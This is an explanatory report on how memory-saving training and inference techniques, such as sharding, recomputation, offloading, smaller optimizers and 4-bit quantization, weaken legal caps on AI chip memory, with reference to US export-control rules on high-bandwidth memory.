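# How memory-saving algorithms weaken limits on AI hardware memory

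## What a memory cap limits and what it means for one to decay

An AI chip combines a processor, which does arithmetic, with memory, which holds the numbers the processor works on. In data-centre AI chips, most of this memory is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacks of memory chips that sit right beside the processor and deliver data much faster than a server's ordinary memory. Governments that want to limit AI through its hardware can limit either part. A compute cap is a legal or treaty limit on the arithmetic operations in a training run or on the hardware's processing power. A memory cap is a legal or treaty limit on the capacity or bandwidth of the hardware's memory, per chip or in total.

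Regulators target HBM because few companies make it and advanced AI chips need it. According to AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory* (2026), three companies (SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea, and Micron of the United States) make 97% of it. Wang's *Export Controls and HBM* puts HBM at half or more of an AI chip's cost. Manufacturers also make HBM separately from the processor and join the two later, so a government can control the memory as a separate product.

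Engineers keep finding ways to run and train the same model with less memory, so a cap fixed in bytes, or in bytes per second, restricts less each year. This weakening is cap decay, and its speed depends on what occupies the memory.

### What fills the memory

A language model is stored as a very long list of numbers, called weights or parameters. Training sets their values. A model with 70 billion weights takes up 140 gigabytes (GB) at 16 bits (two bytes) per weight. The weights must be in memory whenever the model trains or runs.

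The second large use of memory arises when the model writes text. A model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one, and the calculation for each new token draws on all the text before it. To avoid repeating earlier calculations, each layer of the model stores two lists of numbers for every earlier token, a key and a value, which together make up the KV cache. Suppose the 70-billion-weight model has 80 layers and each key and each value contains 1,024 numbers of two bytes. One token of text then takes 2 × 80 × 1,024 × 2 = 327,680 bytes, or about 0.33 megabytes. A conversation of 3,000 tokens needs about 1 GB, and a document of 100,000 tokens about 33 GB. Every user has a separate cache, so a busy service can easily use more memory for caches than for weights.

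Training also requires memory for activations, gradients and optimizer states. Activations are the intermediate results of the forward pass, in which the model processes a batch of text. The training program keeps them to compute the gradients, which give the direction and size of the change to each weight that would reduce the model's error. Optimizer states are running averages of past gradients and usually a high-precision copy of each weight. With Adam, the most common family of training algorithms, a standard recipe uses two bytes per weight for the weight itself, two for its gradient and twelve for the optimizer states. That makes 16 bytes per weight, or 1,120 GB for the example model, before any activations.

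| Contents | Size in the 70-billion-weight example | In training | In use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 140 GB | Yes | Yes |
| KV cache | 0.33 MB per token, per user | Where training includes writing text | Yes |
| Activations | Grows with the text processed per step | Yes, for the whole pass | Briefly, one layer at a time |
| Gradients | 140 GB | Yes | No |
| Optimizer states | 840 GB | Yes | No |

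So training needs several times the memory of use, mostly because of the extra data the training algorithm stores. Training and use have become less distinct, though. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, pointed out that developers now run models as part of making them, both to generate synthetic training data and to do reinforcement learning, in which the model writes many attempts and the training algorithm reinforces the good ones. Developers who do this need memory for KV caches during a training run.

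### Capacity and bandwidth

Memory capacity is how many bytes a memory can hold. Memory bandwidth is how many bytes per second the processor can read from it or write to it. AI Frontiers compares HBM to both a factory's stockroom (capacity) and its conveyor belt (bandwidth). Bandwidth is the less intuitive constraint, and often the tighter one for running models.

Running a model has two stages. In prefill the chip processes the user's input, and since all the input tokens are available from the start, it can read each weight once and apply it to thousands of tokens. Arithmetic is usually the bottleneck there. In decode the model writes its answer, and each token has to wait for the one before. For a single user the chip must read all the weights, plus that user's KV cache, to produce one token. This gives a simple upper bound:

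tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token

Intel lists a capacity of 128 GB and a bandwidth of 3,700 GB per second for the add-in card version of its Gaudi 3. The example model doesn't fit on that card at 16 bits per weight. At 8 bits it takes 70 GB and fits, and the bound is 3,700 ÷ 70, or about 53 tokens per second. If the user has supplied a 100,000-token document, the chip must also read 33 GB of cache for every token, and the bound drops to about 36. At 4 bits, the weights take only 35 GB, and with a short conversation the bound rises to about 106.

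A faster processor would not change these figures. Each token takes roughly two operations per weight, so generating 53 tokens per second takes about 7 trillion operations per second, while this class of chip can do many hundreds of trillions. Most of the processor sits idle, waiting for data. In 1994, according to AI Frontiers, William Wulf and Sally McKee coined the term "memory wall" for this growing gap between processor speed and memory bandwidth.

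Operators use much of the idle arithmetic by serving many users at once, since one read of the weights can serve all of them. Memory capacity limits how many users fit, because each needs a separate cache. After 70 GB of weights, the Gaudi 3 card has 58 GB left, enough for 58 users with 1 GB of cache each (ignoring overheads). Each decoding step then reads the full 128 GB, which the card can do about 29 times per second, so each user gets about 29 tokens per second and the card produces about 1,700 in total. If an engineer halves the size of each cache, the card fits 116 users at the same speed, and total output doubles to about 3,400 tokens per second. The card's memory capacity and bandwidth, which a regulator might cap, stay the same.

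Nvidia designed the H20 chip for China to stay within US limits on processing power, which did not cover memory. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) cites an estimate that the H20 is six times less powerful than the H200, a better Nvidia chip of the same generation. Yet the Institute for Progress found the H20 to be 20% faster at running models than the H100, which the US had already banned from sale to China. The H20 is faster because of its memory, so the institute proposed that the US also use memory bandwidth to decide whether a chip needs an export licence.

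### Memory limits in US export law

The United States has written memory into its export controls three times since late 2024, with a different measure each time.

In December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department's export-control office, began controlling the memory itself. Its *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) introduced a licence requirement for high-bandwidth memory (HBM) whose "memory bandwidth density", the bandwidth of the stack or package divided by its area, exceeds 2 GB per second per square millimetre. A stack with a footprint of 100 square millimetres therefore needs a licence above 200 GB per second. BIS chose density over plain bandwidth so that chip makers couldn't avoid the control by using more, smaller stacks. The requirement applies to exports to China, Macau and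 the other countries under a US arms embargo, and BIS presumes it will deny licences for buyers with headquarters there.

This is only indirectly a memory cap. Every HBM stack in production at the time exceeded 2 GB per second per square millimetre, so the threshold is a near-ban on HBM as a separate product, but it doesn't limit how much HBM a chip may carry. The entry doesn't cover HBM that a manufacturer has already packaged with a processor, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) judges the finished chip by its processing power. An exception also allows US and allied companies to send HBM below 3.3 GB per second per square millimetre to a packaging site, provided they keep count of what comes back. The February 2025 regulation text, in BIS's *License Exception High Bandwidth Memory (HBM)*, has the same 3.3 figure.

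According to AI Frontiers, several Taiwanese companies reportedly used the packaging exclusion by attaching Samsung HBM loosely to very simple processors, so that a buyer in China could remove it. The research firm SemiAnalysis judges that this trade has since stopped.

The second limit ended licence-free exports of the H20 to China. NVIDIA (2025) disclosed in a securities filing that on 9 April 2025 the US government had told it to obtain a licence before exporting to China the H20 or any other chip that reaches the H20's "memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth, or combination thereof". Interconnect bandwidth is the rate at which a chip exchanges data with other chips and the rest of the server. In its results for that quarter, NVIDIA (2025) recorded a $4.5 billion charge for unsold H20 stock and purchase commitments.

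The numbers behind this requirement are less certain than its wording because they are second-hand, and they deserve less weight than Nvidia's filing. investingLive's *Financial Times reports that Intel will need license to export AI chips* (2025) relays press reports that Intel told its Chinese customers a licence would be needed for any chip with 1,400 GB per second of memory bandwidth, 1,100 GB per second of input-output bandwidth, or 1,700 GB per second for the two together. These thresholds are far below the H20's memory bandwidth of about 4,000 GB per second. The strict form of the policy was short-lived. By the end of July, Fortune (2025) reported, the administration had signalled that it might allow H20 sales after all.

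The third limit is the clearest case of a memory cap per chip. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) took effect on 15 January 2026. A chip bound for China or Macau qualifies for case-by-case review if its "total DRAM bandwidth" is under 6,500 GB per second and its total processing performance (TPP) is under 21,000. HBM is a type of DRAM, and TPP is a chip's peak operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it operates on. BIS presumes denial for chips above either limit. The H200, at 4,800 GB per second, is under both limits, and so is the H20. Political decisions can loosen a cap faster than any algorithm, since in nine months the government went from stopping a chip because of its memory bandwidth to considering sales of a faster one.

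The January 2026 rule does not cap memory capacity, though exporters must report how much memory is in the chip's package and an independent laboratory must confirm the figure. BIS defined total DRAM bandwidth to include HBM and memory outside the package, but to exclude memory that the chip reaches over an interconnect, provided that the exporter has counted the traffic as interconnect bandwidth. The rule does not cap interconnect bandwidth either, so a chip that fetches data from a server's ordinary memory over such a link can have more memory available than the 6,500 limit would suggest.

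The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has since issued another major rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November 2026 and targets Chinese companies that rent computing power abroad. Its main threshold is a compute cap. According to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), exporters need a licence for chips going to any data centre, or group of linked data centres, that provides more than 12 million TPP to such companies. That is roughly 760 H200s. This control does not cover standalone HBM.

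### How a cap decays

Let memory efficiency be the factor by which the memory needed for a given task has fallen since a given date, and suppose it grows by a factor of g each year. A task that needed M bytes at the start needs M ÷ g^t after t years, so a fixed cap of C bytes then permits what a cap of C × g^t bytes permitted at the start. If g = 3, a 128 GB cap is equivalent to a starting cap of 384 GB after one year and 1,152 GB after two. The latter is about enough for the weights, gradients and optimizer states of the example model.

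The force of the cap has halved when g^t = 2, that is, when developers can do within it what would once have taken twice the memory. Solving for t and converting to months gives

half-life = 12 × ln 2 ÷ ln g

The half-life is 7.6 months if bandwidth needs fall threefold each year (g = 3), 4.6 months if they fall sixfold (g = 6), and 3.6 months if they fall tenfold (g = 10). By the same formula, if needs fell threefold each year, BIS would have to lower its limit from 6,500 GB per second to about 720 by January 2028 for it to restrain as much as it did in January 2026.

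The formula is only as accurate as its value of g, which is easy to overstate. A saving counts only if the model still does the same task equally well, so a model that fits in a quarter of the memory but makes more mistakes hasn't saved a factor of four. Many savings also happen only once. Going from 16-bit to 4-bit weights saves a factor of four, but that 12-bit reduction can't be repeated because only four bits remain. A smooth curve like g^t summarizes separate inventions over some period, and the next period may not bring as many.

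Memory also has no single g, because a cap on capacity and a cap on bandwidth can decay at different speeds on the same hardware. Using fewer bits per weight reduces both the bytes that a chip must hold and the bytes that it must read. A "mixture of experts" design, in which each token passes through only a fraction of the weights, reduces the reading for each token but not the storage. Offloading, which means keeping data in ordinary server memory or on solid-state drives and fetching it when needed, frees HBM capacity but adds traffic over slow links.

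### Caps per chip and caps on a total

The unit a cap applies to matters at least as much as the amount of memory it allows. Suppose a treaty allowed only 32 GB of HBM per chip. Training the example model takes 1,120 GB before activations, which is 9 chips at 128 GB each or 35 chips at 32 GB. Developers routinely split models across many chips, a practice called sharding. Together, the smaller chips can hold the same model, and their bandwidths add up because they all read their shares at the same time. Sharding requires extra chips and a great deal of traffic between them. That traffic may be why the April 2025 requirement covered interconnect bandwidth alongside memory bandwidth.

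A per-chip cap on capacity is weak even before it decays, because sharding already works. Sharding doesn't weaken a cap on a country's total HBM, because 35 chips of 32 GB contain about as much memory as 9 chips of 128 GB. Lower-precision weights and smaller KV caches weaken both kinds of cap. Offloading does too, as long as the cap counts HBM and ignores ordinary memory.

None of the US rules described above caps total memory in bytes, but two of them limit it in effect. The January 2026 rule limits exports of each chip model to China and Macau to half of what the maker has shipped to US customers. BIS counts this in TPP, but limiting the number of identical chips also limits their total memory. Tang and Tran cite an estimate that the quota would allow just under a million H200s, which at 141 GB each would carry about 140 petabytes of HBM. In *New BIS Licensing Policy for H200s*, the Institute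 for AI Policy and Strategy judged that even exports within this quota would dramatically improve China's capabilities.

The December 2024 HBM control limits the total number of AI chips that Chinese chip makers can build, because each chip needs HBM. AI Frontiers estimates, with high uncertainty, that China's domestic HBM production in 2026 would be enough for about 600,000 chips comparable to the H100. However, the control restricts only new supply. AI Frontiers also reports that Chinese companies bought about 13 million HBM stacks from Samsung before the control took effect, enough for about 1.6 million of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips.

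Whether decay defeats a cap depends on the cap's purpose, and Tang and Tran find that US policy has never settled whether the aim is to cap Chinese capability, slow it or shape the conditions of its growth. If the aim is to keep everyone below a dangerous level of capability, g weakens the cap in full. But if it is to keep one country behind another, published memory savings help both sides, and the gap in hardware persists. Under the 50% rule, the ratio of Chinese to American chips doesn't decay, but the amount of AI work that a million H200s can do grows with every software improvement.

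## Training memory by arithmetic: recomputation, sharding and offloading

Rajbhandari, Rasley and colleagues (2019), in *ZeRO*, split the 16 bytes per weight that training with Adam requires into five parts:

| Part | Bytes per weight | 70-billion-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Weight, 16-bit | 2 | 140 GB |
| Gradient, 16-bit | 2 | 140 GB |
| Weight, 32-bit copy | 4 | 280 GB |
| Running average of gradients (momentum), 32-bit | 4 | 280 GB |
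| Running average of squared gradients (variance), 32-bit | 4 | 280 GB |
| Total | 16 | 1,120 GB |

The chip calculates with the 16-bit weights because 16-bit arithmetic is faster. The training program also keeps a 32-bit copy because one step changes most weights only slightly, and rounding to 16 bits would erase many of those changes. Adam uses the two averages to set a separate step size for each weight.

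Sharding, recomputation and offloading change where these numbers are stored or when the chip computes them. They don't change the training calculation, so the finished model is the same up to rounding. Smaller optimizers do change the calculation, so they have to be judged on the quality of the model as well as the memory they save.

### Sharding removes duplicate copies

The simplest way to train on many chips is data parallelism. Every chip holds the whole model, processes its own share of the text, and averages its gradients with those of the other chips. With 64 chips, that means 64 copies of the same 1,120 GB. (No real chip could hold even one, so developers also had to cut the model itself into pieces.)

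Rajbhandari and colleagues removed the duplicates in stages. If each chip updates only 1/N of the weights, it needs only 1/N of the optimizer states and can discard the gradients for all the other weights. The weights are harder to split because every chip needs all of them during a training step, but it needs only one layer at a time. Each chip therefore stores 1/N of the weights. The chips that store a layer's weights broadcast them just before the others need them, and the others delete them after use.

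| What the chips divide among themselves | Bytes per weight on each chip | Each chip, N = 64 | All 64 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16 | 1,120 GB | 71,680 GB |
| Optimizer states | 4 + 12/N | 293 GB | 18,760 GB |
| Optimizer states and gradients | 2 + 14/N | 155 GB | 9,940 GB |
| Optimizer states, gradients and weights | 16/N | 17.5 GB | 1,120 GB |

Dividing the optimizer states and gradients among chips adds no communication. Dividing the weights as well raises each chip's traffic by half, from two numbers per weight per step to three. For the example model at 16 bits, traffic rises from 280 GB to 420 GB per chip per step.

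Lowering a per-chip memory cap does little to counter sharding. If a regulator cuts the cap from 32 GB to 8 GB, the developer can use 256 chips instead of 64 and store 4.4 GB on each.

Sharding also cut total memory by a factor of 64, but only because 63 of the 64 copies were duplicates. The total is now one copy, 1,120 GB, and sharding it across more chips doesn't change the total. Microsoft released the method as open-source software in 2020, so the baseline for a cap set today on total memory already includes that saving.

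Rajbhandari and colleagues tested the two divisions that require less communication between chips, and only analysed the third, which splits the weights. On 400 Nvidia V100 chips, they trained models of 100 billion weights at over 38 trillion operations per second per chip. The older method, which splits the arithmetic of each layer across chips, reached about 5 trillion, less than 5% of the hardware's peak, on a 40-billion-weight model that spanned two servers. It was slow because it sends a lot of data between chips, and bandwidth per link dropped from 300 GB per second inside a server to 12.5 GB per second between servers.

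### Recomputing activations

The backward pass computes the gradients layer by layer, from last to first, and needs each layer's activations to do so. A plain training program keeps those activations in memory until the backward pass reaches their layer.

Chen, Xu and colleagues (2016), in *Training Deep Nets with Sublinear Memory Cost*, proposed discarding most activations and computing them again when needed. In a network of 81 layers, for example, the program stores only the activations at the start of each block of nine layers. When the backward pass reaches a block, the program reruns the forward pass through it from the stored activations, uses the results and discards them. It therefore holds at most nine starting points and the activations within one block, or 18 layers' worth instead of 81. In general, the memory needed for activations grows with √n for n layers.

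Recomputation adds one extra forward pass to each training step. A backward pass takes about twice the arithmetic of a forward pass, so the extra pass increases the arithmetic per step by about a third. With this method, Chen and colleagues cut the memory for a 1,000-layer image network from 48 GB to 7 GB. Memory can be reduced further, so that it grows only with log n for a network of n layers, but the forward arithmetic then grows with n log n.

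In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, some activations are much cheaper to recompute than others. Korthikanti, Casper and colleagues (2022), in *Reducing Activation Recomputation in Large Transformer Models*, counted them for a standard layer at 16 bits:

activation bytes per layer = s × b × h × (34 + 5 × a × s ÷ h)

*s* is the number of tokens in a sequence, *b* is the number of sequences the chip processes at once, *h* is the model's width (how many numbers represent one token), and *a* is the number of attention heads, which are parallel copies of the attention calculation. The term containing *a* comes from attention scores. A layer computes a score for every pair of tokens, so this term grows with the square of the sequence length.

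GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-weight model of 2020, has 96 layers with 96 attention heads each, a sequence length s of 2,048 and a hidden size h of 12,288. The attention term is then 80, and everything else adds 34. The activations for a single sequence take 2.9 GB per layer, or 275 GB for the whole model. If the program keeps only each layer's input and recomputes the rest, the total drops to 4.8 GB.

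Korthikanti and colleagues found a much better compromise: discarding only the attention scores, which take up 80 of the 114 units but need little arithmetic to recompute. This "selective" recomputation saves 70% of GPT-3's activation memory and adds 2.7% to the arithmetic. For MT-NLG, a 530-billion-weight model, it saves 65% and adds 1.6%.

They also timed one layer of a 22-billion-weight model and found that full recomputation lengthened the forward and backward passes by 39%, and selective recomputation by 7%. Selective recomputation's overhead fell to 4% when they added sequence parallelism, which splits up activations that the usual eight-chip arrangement duplicates on every chip. Together, the two techniques cut activation memory about fivefold, and whole training steps ran 29% to 32% faster than with full recomputation.

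Some of that fivefold saving again comes from sharding. By the paper's formulas, the eight chips together held 184 units for GPT-3 before the change. Removing duplicates cuts this to 114, and discarding the attention scores cuts it to 34. Only the last step reduces the memory a single copy needs, so only that step would keep weakening a cap on total memory once the duplicates are gone.

Recomputation also makes a memory cap easier to meet and a compute cap harder to meet. A developer who is short of memory but has plenty of processors will readily do a third more arithmetic. Under a compute cap that counts every operation the hardware performs, full recomputation would use a quarter of the allowance.

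Which results are best to recompute depends on the length of the text. Attention is quick to recompute at GPT-3's 2,048 tokens, but at 512,000 tokens Yang, Lin and colleagues (2026) found in *OOM* that it was by far the slowest part of the model they measured: the forward pass took 3.18 seconds in a full-attention layer, against about 0.1 seconds in each recurrent or expert layer. Their system therefore saves attention's results in ordinary memory instead of recomputing them, which shortened a training step from 260 to 200.5 seconds and took 161 GiB (a GiB is about 1.07 GB). It then discards half of the saved layer inputs and recomputes them through the faster layers, which frees 160 GiB but takes 2.8% more time.

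### Smaller optimizer states

Optimizer states make up 12 of the 16 bytes. 8-bit Adam stores each of the two averages in one byte instead of four, which cuts the total to 10 bytes per weight. Muon, a newer optimizer, keeps only the momentum. It replaces Adam's second average with a short series of matrix multiplications on the momentum, which even out the size of the update in different directions.

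| Optimizer | Bytes per weight | 70-billion-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Adam, 32-bit averages | 16 | 1,120 GB |
| Muon, 32-bit momentum | 12 | 840 GB |
| Adam, 8-bit averages | 10 | 700 GB |
| Muon, 8-bit momentum | 9 | 630 GB |

These savings come within a single copy, so they weaken per-chip and total caps alike. They are also limited. The weight, its gradient and the 32-bit copy take 8 bytes, so even an optimizer that stored no averages would only halve the budget. Lower-precision training formats could shrink those 8 bytes. In practice Muon saves a little less than the table shows, since developers usually keep Adam for weights that don't form an ordinary layer matrix.

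Some set-ups also avoid storing all the gradients at once. *GreedySnake* (Yin and Qian, 2025) describes a common trick in which the program updates each layer as soon as the backward pass has finished with it, then frees that layer's gradients. The trick conflicts with gradient clipping, a safeguard that scales down unusually large updates, because the program needs all the gradients to calculate how large the update is.

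Experiments are needed to tell whether an optimizer that uses less memory trains an equally good model. Rajbhandari and colleagues pointed out that earlier memory-saving optimizers, which kept coarser statistics, could affect whether training converges.

DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a training run that used Muon. The larger of the Chinese company's two models has 1.6 trillion weights and was trained on 33 trillion tokens. Its training state would take 25.6 terabytes (TB) at 16 bytes per weight, or about 19.2 TB at Muon's 12 bytes. DeepSeek says it chose Muon for faster convergence and more stable training, so the memory saving was a by-product.

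Muon is harder to shard than Adam. Adam treats every weight separately, so the program can cut a matrix anywhere and give the pieces to different chips, but Muon needs the whole gradient matrix. DeepSeek's engineers therefore assigned whole matrices to chips, using a packing algorithm to balance the load, and padded each chip's share to the size of the largest, which took less than 10% extra memory. They also limited how many chips shared the non-expert weights. Any chips beyond that limit repeated the same updates, which added computation but saved memory. The expert weights consist of many small matrices, so they needed no such limit and the padding was negligible. The engineers rounded the expert gradients to 16 bits before the chips exchanged them, which halved that traffic.

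DeepSeek also refined recomputation. Most programs keep or discard a whole module's activations together. DeepSeek's lets a programmer mark individual arrays of numbers, then finds the smallest calculation that would restore each one and inserts it into the backward pass. DeepSeek used the freed memory to widen the connections between layers in DeepSeek-V4, which increases activation memory. With selective recomputation and other optimizations, the wider connections made a pipeline stage take only 6.7% longer. When developers use saved memory for a more demanding design like this, their total memory use doesn't fall, but they get more from it.

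### Moving the training state into ordinary memory

Offloading moves training state out of HBM. ZeRO-Offload, an early system related to ZeRO, moved optimizer states to the ordinary memory of the server's main processor (CPU). ZeRO-Infinity extended this to solid-state drives in 2021.

ZeRO-Offload also runs the Adam update on the CPU. The update takes only a few operations per weight, but it reads and rewrites all 12 bytes of that weight's optimizer state, and sending those bytes to the AI chip and back would congest the link. Instead, the link carries only each weight's two-byte gradient to the CPU and the updated two-byte weight back.

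*MegaTrain* (Yuan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) keeps the entire state in ordinary memory and uses the AI chip only as a workspace. The program copies one layer's weights into a buffer on the chip, and while the chip computes that layer, the program copies the next layer's weights into a second buffer. On the backward pass, the program copies the weights in again, the chip recomputes activations block by block, and each layer's gradients move to the CPU as soon as they're ready. A layer of the example model has 1.75 GB of weights, so two buffers take 3.5 GB no matter how many layers there are. In one test, Yuan and colleagues increased a model from 28 to 180 layers, or from 7.6 to 43 billion weights. The allocation on the chip stayed at 3.83 GB, and the speed fell by a fifth.

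The speed of the link decides whether the chip has to wait. A layer with P weights has 2P bytes, which take 2P ÷ B seconds over a link of B bytes per second. The forward pass takes about two operations per weight per token, so with T tokens in the batch, a chip that performs F operations per second needs 2PT ÷ F seconds. The transfer hides completely behind the arithmetic if

T ≥ F ÷ B

The layer's size cancels out. For a chip that sustains 250 trillion operations per second, the required batch is:

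| Link | Speed in one direction | Tokens needed per chip |
|---|---|---|
| Solid-state drive | 5 GB/s | 50,000 |
| PCIe Gen4, a standard link between CPU and chip | 26 GB/s | 9,600 |
| Nvidia's GH200, with CPU and AI chip in one package | 450 GB/s | 560 |

Below the threshold, speed falls in proportion, so a batch of 2,400 tokens over PCIe would leave the chip idle three-quarters of the time. When Yuan and colleagues removed the second buffer, the chip had to wait for transfers instead of computing during them, and its speed dropped from 266 to 183 trillion operations per second.

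A faster link also reduces the HBM a chip needs, because it allows smaller batches, which have fewer activations. Suppose the example model is 8,192 numbers wide. Storing the inputs of the model's 80 layers then takes about 1.3 megabytes per token. With a PCIe link and a batch of 9,600 tokens, the chip needs 12.6 GB for the layer inputs, 3.5 GB for the weight buffers, 1.75 GB for one layer's gradients and 2.7 GB for one layer's other activations. The total is about 21 GB of HBM (ignoring the output layer and other overheads) for a model whose training state is 1,120 GB. With the GH200's link, it would be about 6 GB. Sharding can't reduce total memory below one full copy of the training state, but that copy can be spread across all kinds of memory, so the limit doesn't apply to a cap that counts only HBM.

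Drives are harder to use because each step must also read and write the optimizer states. For the example model, that means reading 840 GB and writing 840 GB back, which takes about 336 seconds at 5 GB per second. The chip could process about 200,000 tokens in that time, so the batch must be at least that large to keep it busy.

Only a small part of a large batch fits on the chip at once, so the program splits the batch into micro-batches and adds up their gradients. ZeRO-Infinity runs each micro-batch through the whole model, so it fetches every weight twice per micro-batch and keeps moving the running gradient totals back and forth. Yin and Qian's GreedySnake instead runs all the micro-batches through one layer before starting the next. For the example model with eight micro-batches, their formulas give 6,440 GB of weight and gradient traffic per step in ZeRO-Infinity's order and 560 GB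 in GreedySnake's. Activation traffic goes up, but activations grow only in proportion to the model's width, while weights grow with its square.

On a single Nvidia A100, GreedySnake trained a 65-billion-weight model 1.96 times as fast as ZeRO-Infinity and a 175-billion-weight model 2.53 times as fast. This speedup doesn't save more memory, but it still weakens a memory cap because it reduces the slowdown from training with less HBM.

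### Models above 100 billion weights on one to four chips

Yuan and colleagues trained models of up to 120 billion weights on one Nvidia H200 with 1.5 TB of ordinary memory. *Horizon-LM* (2026) reports the same maximum on the same hardware and concludes that ordinary memory now sets the limit for training on a single server.

The 120-billion-weight figure is consistent with the arithmetic only because Yuan and colleagues leave out the 32-bit copy and count 12 bytes per weight. That gives 1,440 GB, which just fits. At the standard 16 bytes, the model would need 1,920 GB, which wouldn't fit, so "full precision" in the paper's title is somewhat overstated. In their tests, accuracy was within 0.2 percentage points of conventional training, but they tested only fine-tuning on maths problems, using models with 7 and 14 billion weights. The 120-billion-weight model is also a mixture of experts,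 so each token uses only a small part of it. The largest ordinary model they trained had 72 billion weights.

Training slowed only modestly as models grew in the sizes they measured most closely. A GH200 sustained 284 trillion operations per second with 7 billion weights and over 250 trillion with 32 billion. An A100 on a PCIe link, with a nominal peak of 312 trillion, fell from 128 to 114 trillion over the same range. *SuperOffload* (2025) also exploits the GH200's fast link. It trains 50 billion weights on four of these chips, 2.5 times the largest model that ZeRO-Offload could handle there, with up to three times the throughput. Older systems did poorly on this hardware because their designers had assumed a slow link.

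The best evidence for models above 100 billion weights comes from Yang and colleagues, because they kept the 32-bit copy and reported the speed at full size. They used four H100s to train Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, a mixture-of-experts model that uses about 10 billion of its 122 billion weights for each token. The chips have 320 GB of HBM in total, and the run occupied 1,612 GiB of ordinary memory. It processed up to 10,900 tokens per second. Three competing offloading systems ran out of ordinary memory on the same server before completing a step. In a separate test on a 35-billion-weight model, the loss on unseen text stayed within 0.11% of that of conventional training over runs of about 16 million tokens.

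Those 10,900 tokens per second amount to roughly 160 trillion useful operations per second per chip, about a sixth of an H100's peak. Mixture-of-experts models are hard to offload because every expert's weights must cross the link, while each token uses only a few experts. The required batch is therefore multiplied by the ratio of total to active weights, here about 12, which raises the PCIe requirement from 9,600 tokens per chip to about 117,000. Yang and colleagues used up to 262,000 per chip.

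They also measured how much extra HBM speeds up training when a model can train without it. With the 35-billion-weight model on four H100s, a step took 8.48 seconds when the system streamed all the experts from ordinary memory and used 11.4 GiB on each chip. When it kept some experts' training state on the chips and used 64.8 GiB, the step took 5.02 seconds. Here, using less than a fifth of the memory on each chip still allowed training at about 60% of the speed. A memory cap in that range would slow training rather than prevent it.

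### Whether a run that fits can finish

Byte accounting can show that a model fits in memory, but training it may still take too long. At 10,900 tokens per second, the four-H100 system processes a billion tokens, enough for a substantial fine-tuning job, in about 25 hours. It would take 96 years to process the 33 trillion tokens that DeepSeek used.

People who build these systems have known about this gap from the start. Rajbhandari and colleagues calculated in 2019 that a trillion-weight model would fit on 1,024 V100s, using about 16 GB of memory on each, but estimated that training it would take 140 days on optimistic assumptions and more likely over a year. Korthikanti and colleagues warned that a model fitted onto one chip by swapping weights in and out can take unrealistically long to train.

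A frontier run needs far more chips for arithmetic than for holding the training state. The 19.2 TB training state of DeepSeek-V4's larger model, for example, would fit on 137 H200s. Training takes about six operations per active weight per token, and 49 billion weights are active for each token, so the full run needs roughly 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations. If each chip sustains 400 trillion operations per second, 137 chips would take 5.6 years. To finish in 90 days, a developer would need about 3,100 chips, which together have 440 TB of HBM, 23 times the size of the training state.

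If a regulator cut the HBM on those chips to an eighth, together they would still have nearly three times the memory needed for the state. The developer would have less room for activations, and recomputation and extra traffic would slow training, but sharding alone would make the model fit. A memory cap can still stop such a run by limiting how many chips anyone can build, as the US control on HBM exports does, but it is much less likely to stop one by leaving too little memory for the model.

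Memory is a tighter limit on work that needs few chips, such as fine-tuning an existing model, but offloading has mostly removed that limit. Reinforcement learning benefits less because the model must generate its attempts before it trains on them. The training steps can also stream weights from ordinary memory, but during decoding, each transfer of a layer's weights is used for only one token per attempt.

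## Controlled tests of low-bit weights

Quantization stores each weight in fewer bits, which reduces both the memory a model takes up and the data a chip reads per token. Unlike sharding and offloading, it also changes the model, because rounding weights to 4 bits, for example, alters the values that training produced. Experiments are needed to measure how much worse the rounded model is.

### How rounding to 4 bits works

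Four bits can represent 16 values. In the usual 4-bit floating-point format (FP4), these are 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, each with a plus or minus sign. Most weights are far smaller than the nonzero values, so the program splits the weights into blocks and stores a number for each block, called a scale, that stretches its weights to fit the format. For example, a block might contain the four weights 0.30, −0.11, 0.04 and −0.02.

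1. The largest weight is 0.30 and the largest value in the format is 6, so the scale is 0.30 ÷ 6 = 0.05.
2. Dividing each weight by the scale gives 6, −2.2, 0.8 and −0.4.
3. Rounding to the nearest available values gives 6, −2, 1 and −0.5, which the program stores in 4 bits each.
4. When the chip needs the weights, it multiplies by the scale and gets 0.30, −0.10, 0.05 and −0.025.

No weight is off by more than 0.01. But a single outlier can make the rest of its block round to zero. If the first weight were 3.00, the scale would be 0.5 and the other three weights would become −0.22, 0.08 and −0.04, which all round to zero.

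Smaller blocks limit the damage but need more scales. Nvidia's *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) describes the two 4-bit formats that the company's current chips support. MXFP4, an open standard, uses one 8-bit scale for every 32 weights, for a total of 4 + 8/32 = 4.25 bits per weight. NVFP4, Nvidia's own format, uses one 8-bit scale for every 16 weights, for a total of 4.5 bits per weight (plus a single 32-bit scale for the whole matrix, which adds a negligible amount).

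MXFP4's scales must also be powers of two. In the example, the scale would have to be 0.0625 instead of 0.05, so the weight of 0.30 would be divided to give 4.8, rounded to 4 and decoded as 0.25. NVFP4 allows scales between powers of two, so it preserves the largest weight in each block almost exactly.

For a sense of the savings, DeepSeek (2026) gives the size of its V4.1-Flash model as 552 billion weights. Whatever format the company itself uses, those weights would take up:

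| Format | Bits per weight | 552 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 16 | 1,104 GB |
| NVFP4 | 4.5 | 311 GB |
| MXFP4 | 4.25 | 293 GB |

The weights would need eight H200s at 16 bits and three in either 4-bit format. These counts exclude another 196 billion parameters of lookup memory, according to *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash*, vLLM's guide to running the model. In practice, developers leave the most sensitive layers at higher precision. If a tenth of the weights stayed at 16 bits and the rest went to MXFP4, the average would be 5.4 bits per weight and the total 374 GB. That would reduce memory by a factor of three compared with 16 bits, instead of 3.8.

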